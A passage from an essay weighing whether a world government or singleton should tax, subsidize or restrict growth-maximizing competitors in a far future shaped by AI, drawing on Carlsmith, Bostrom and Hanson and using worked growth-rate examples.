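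Binding everyone who rejects the rule may not be possible. An enforcer of the limits would have to foresee threats, survive internal conflicts, and keep its own values from drifting without forbidding people to learn or change their minds. Carlsmith also warns that people who call for more control tend to imagine the version they would like best. They might instead get a totalitarian state, or an incompetent one that acts like a guild or monopoly and shuts out anyone with a better idea, and experiment and discovery might stop.

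Tyranny could also last longer if it were global. A post on Econlib (2005) argues that totalitarian states have trouble with succession. To keep up with freer rivals, they have to expose their future leaders to outside ideas, which can destroy those leaders' faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals. AI could remove the succession problem, since an AI doesn't have to age or die, and Assadi notes that people might be able to reset one whose goals had drifted. Assadi presents this as a way for humanity to preserve its chosen values, but a dictator could use it too.

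Nor could anyone leave, which is one reason the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* opposes a global state.

IEET's *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* objects that such critics count the visible harm governments do and overlook the harm from having no government. It argues that even the worst of Stalin's rule affected the average person less than living without a government, as in Somalia. This is a weak argument for world government, since the alternative is nearly two hundred governments, most of which keep order at home, but it is a better one for governing dangerous competition between them.

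How much control is worth risking also depends on how bad unlimited competition would be. Carlsmith thinks the result might be less bleak than people assume. Competitors would have to be very intelligent to build spaceships, and consciousness may come with that kind of intelligence. Some cooperation might survive because it is useful. But he thinks such a world could plausibly be terrible, and he doesn't want to take the chance. He concludes that the best futures would require "a good deal" of constraint on competition, at least against power maximizers, despite the dangers. When a questioner said this sounded like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism, Carlsmith agreed that his view was not far from that.

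### Could defense make the limits unnecessary?

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks much of this control may be unnecessary, because defense will probably be stronger than attack in space. The usual reasoning is that whoever reaches a resource first can guard it with a small part of what it yields, while an attacker must send far more across an enormous distance. The commenter puts the chance that defense is stronger at about 80 percent, and estimates that leaving maximizers entirely alone would therefore lose only about 20 percent of the future's expected value. Carlsmith says he often hears this claim and is surprised by people's confidence in it.

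The commenter still sees a need for limits if defense turns out to be weak, and until people know whether it is. A race to launch probes might favor competitors that don't stop to reflect. Physics may also allow *vacuum decay*, a process that would destroy everything it reached. If it does, even a tiny group could be dangerous, and somebody would have to keep watch everywhere.

Strong defense protects what an owner already has, but it doesn't secure a share of what nobody owns yet. Assadi cites the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, who kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Meanwhile, farmers took nearly all the good land on the continents. If human-centered owners could hold a few galaxies forever while maximizers claimed the rest, they would be safe but would have little influence on the future. Defense also does little to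 help a firm whose customers can buy from somebody else.

Assadi offers a way to combine these possibilities. A world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a strong advantage for defense could stop competition from deciding the future. If all three are missing, it is hard to see what else would. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70 percent chance that no world government will form, a 70 percent chance that coordination will then also fail, and a 20 percent chance that defense will be weak in that case. Multiplying these gives about a 10 percent chance that competition will take the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen. So even someone fairly optimistic about defense can't dismiss the problem.

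### Taxes and subsidies instead of equal burdens

Bostrom suggests that a government could protect values that put their holders at a competitive disadvantage without making everyone follow them. In one of his scenarios, minds hand over their thinking to software until no one is conscious. Banning this would sacrifice a lot, because the software is better at many tasks. Bostrom prefers taxing the practice and subsidizing minds that stay conscious. People would then still use the software where it helped most, and the government could set the rates high enough for the conscious minds to thrive.

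Suppose two owners have $100 billion each. The growth maximizer grows at 10 percent a year and the human-centered owner at 7 percent, because its values cost it 3 points. After a year they have $110 billion and $107 billion. If a common rule made the maximizer bear the full cost of those values too, each would have $107 billion. If the government instead took $1.5 billion from the maximizer and gave it to the human-centered owner, each would have $108.5 billion. The transfer removes the disadvantage just as the rule does, but it leaves both owners richer than the rule would, and neither has to change how it works.

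The tax has to bring both kinds of owner to the average growth rate, whatever the size of each group. The tax rate on the maximizers' resources equals the values tax multiplied by the human-centered owners' share of all resources. The table applies this formula to the same growth rates, with taxes and subsidies in percentage points of growth a year.

| Human-centered owners' share | Tax on maximizers | Subsidy to human-centered owners | Growth of both after the transfer |
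|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 2.7 | 9.7% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 8.5% |
| 90% | 2.7 | 0.3 | 7.3% |

Under the common rule, everyone would grow at 7 percent in all three cases. The transfer costs maximizers least when human-centered owners are a small minority, but small minorities rarely control tax policy.

A flat tax on wealth would leave the two types' shares unchanged, so the plan depends on what Bostrom calls separate tax codes for them. A lower burden also gives maximizers less reason to escape. Suppose moving abroad would slow the maximizer's growth by 2 points a year. It would move to avoid a rule that slowed its growth by 3 points, and would then grow 1 point faster than the human-centered owner. But it would stay and pay a tax that slowed its growth by 1.5 points, and it would lose its advantage.

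However, the tax office would have to tell the two types apart. Suppose human-centered owners hold half of all resources, and one small maximizer passes as human-centered by staging sham reviews that slow its growth by 0.1 points. It avoids the tax and collects the subsidy, so it grows at 11.4 percent while honest owners grow at 8.5. The same sham would give it the same 2.9-point lead under the common rule, so transfers are no better than rules at dealing with creative compliance.

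They also don't change how the maximizer behaves. That may satisfy an owner who wants leisure for its own people, but an owner who objects to cruelty would get money while the cruelty continued. Bostrom would add an outright ban on creating the most dangerous types of agent.

He also mentions limiting what entities without the valued qualities may own. A government might, for example, let fully automated companies run mines but not claim new land or asteroids, so that they couldn't win a race for unclaimed resources by being fast. Such limits would be much harder to defend if the maximizer were a person, because the government would be taking away someone's property rights based on what they wanted.

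Bostrom considers whether people who value conscious and playful lives could pay for them without a government program, and gives three reasons for doubt. Powerful maximizers might steal from these people, or get governments to pass laws that favor maximizers. The descendants of people who value such lives might come to want other things. Even if a million people wanted such lives to exist in the distant future, each would know that one contribution made almost no difference, so too few would contribute.

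### Hanson's objections

The institution that set these taxes would have to be a singleton, because a single state that taxed its most productive members would fall behind other states. Bostrom responds to the fear of heavy control by arguing that a singleton could be "a rather minimalist structure" that hardly disturbed people's lives. It could allow new ways of living and working, because it could still step in later if one turned out to be dangerous.

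This reply has some support, because outsiders who start small would take a long time to catch up. An experiment that began with 0.1 percent of the world's resources would take more than three decades to reach half of them, even if it grew 20 percentage points a year faster than everything else. A singleton would therefore have time to act if it noticed the danger early and stayed willing to use its power.

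In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson, a longtime critic of central control, compares a government to a person with changing moods. Someone whose mood changes every month must get through a thousand moods without a fatal one to reach 83. Governments can also fall into despair or delusion. In a divided world, when one power destroys itself, others take its place and resources, but a world government would have no one to replace it. If it had a 0.1 percent chance of destroying civilization each year, its chance of going a thousand years without doing so would be 37 percent, and its chance of going ten thousand would be about 1 in 22,000.

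One Overcoming Bias reader replied that governments don't change their minds so suddenly, since a new mood has to last for years before it has a majority in a legislature. Another argued that war between states is the main cause of mass suicide, so a world government would make it less likely. Hanson's argument works best when each power is too small to destroy the others along with itself. He accepts that a power with enough nuclear weapons could end civilization by itself, and in a divided world several governments have that ability.

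In *Why Excess Regulation?*, Hanson (2026) also argues that firms find and adopt better methods much faster than governments do, and that letting slow adapters steer fast ones is generally bad for the whole system. A reader suggested requiring companies to buy insurance, so that insurers could adjust their demands as they learned about the risks. This might work for accidents, which insurers can price, but not for leisure or kindness, because their loss produces no insurance claims.

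A more basic objection applies to Hanson's standard in Overcoming Bias' *Dangers of Competent Governance*, where he judges societies partly by how biologically adaptive they are. Bostrom and Carlsmith worry that a well-adapted society might contain little that anyone values. A rule that protects what competition would remove is deliberately maladaptive, so calling it maladaptive doesn't show that it is a mistake.

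Hanson does not oppose all strong government. He worries about *cultural drift*, in which societies slide into harmful customs because competition no longer weeds them out, and he knows of no more promising cure than better governance. But he expects the first world government to end badly. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he advises even supporters of world government to work on better methods of governing first, because a later attempt would be more likely to last. This advice is sensible if there is time, but if AI let maximizers grow very quickly, there might be nobody left who could limit them by the time the methods were ready.

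### Whose values would the rule contain?

Better methods of governing would not determine a government's goals, and they would make badly chosen goals more dangerous. Hanson invented *futarchy*, a system in which people choose goals and use betting markets to select the policies most likely to achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, he considers a world government that uses futarchy to preserve itself and keep its residents content. It might be very good at preventing rivals while humanity shrank "comfortably toward extinction".

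Even a well-meant rule covers some costly values and omits others, which can hurt people who hold the omitted ones. Suppose a maximizer grows at 10 percent and two human-centered owners grow at 8. One owner gives up 2 points to have people review their AI's decisions, and the other gives up 2 points to avoid cruel farming methods. A law then requires everyone to carry out reviews at the same cost. The reviewer and the maximizer now both grow at 8 percent, but the owner who avoids cruel farming grows at 6. That owner is still 2 points behind the maximizer and is now also 2 points behind the reviewer, who used to grow at the same rate.

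Sunday closing laws have the same effect. They help a Christian shopkeeper who would have closed on Sunday anyway, but a Jewish shopkeeper who closes on Saturday now loses two days a week.

Lawmakers could let each owner choose from a list of costly practices, but a maximizer would pick whichever was cheapest for it. They could also subsidize every slow-growing owner, regardless of the reason. This would favor no particular value, but it would reward laziness and bad management as much as kindness. Bostrom's approach leaves some room for variety because the government only has to ensure that valued ways of life have somewhere to flourish, and doesn't have to reshape the whole economy around one of them.

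When there are many governments, an owner whose values are left out of the local rule can look for a country that protects them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why We Don't Need World Government to Solve the World's Problems* argues that a world government would stifle this diversity and end "voting with your feet". A treaty that covered only one practice, such as training the most powerful AI models, would take away less diversity and choice than a government with authority over everything.

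Whoever enforced the rule would also decide which competitors were dangerous enough to suppress. Carlsmith calls such competitors "locusts" for most of his talk, but during the questions he regrets the word because it makes them sound like pests. He also reads a Louise Glück poem written from a weed's point of view. His caution matters in practice because a government could describe almost any successful minority as a threat to everyone else's way of life.

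People may come to agree more about values over time. Assadi suggests that many disputes that seem to be about values are really about facts, which better research could settle. People might also discover moral truths, or reach similar conclusions after enough reflection. None of this is certain, and it could happen only if people were free to argue against the rule and change it. Carlsmith counts adequate reflection on what is good as part of goodness itself, so a rule that prevented such reflection would destroy one of the values it was supposed to protect.
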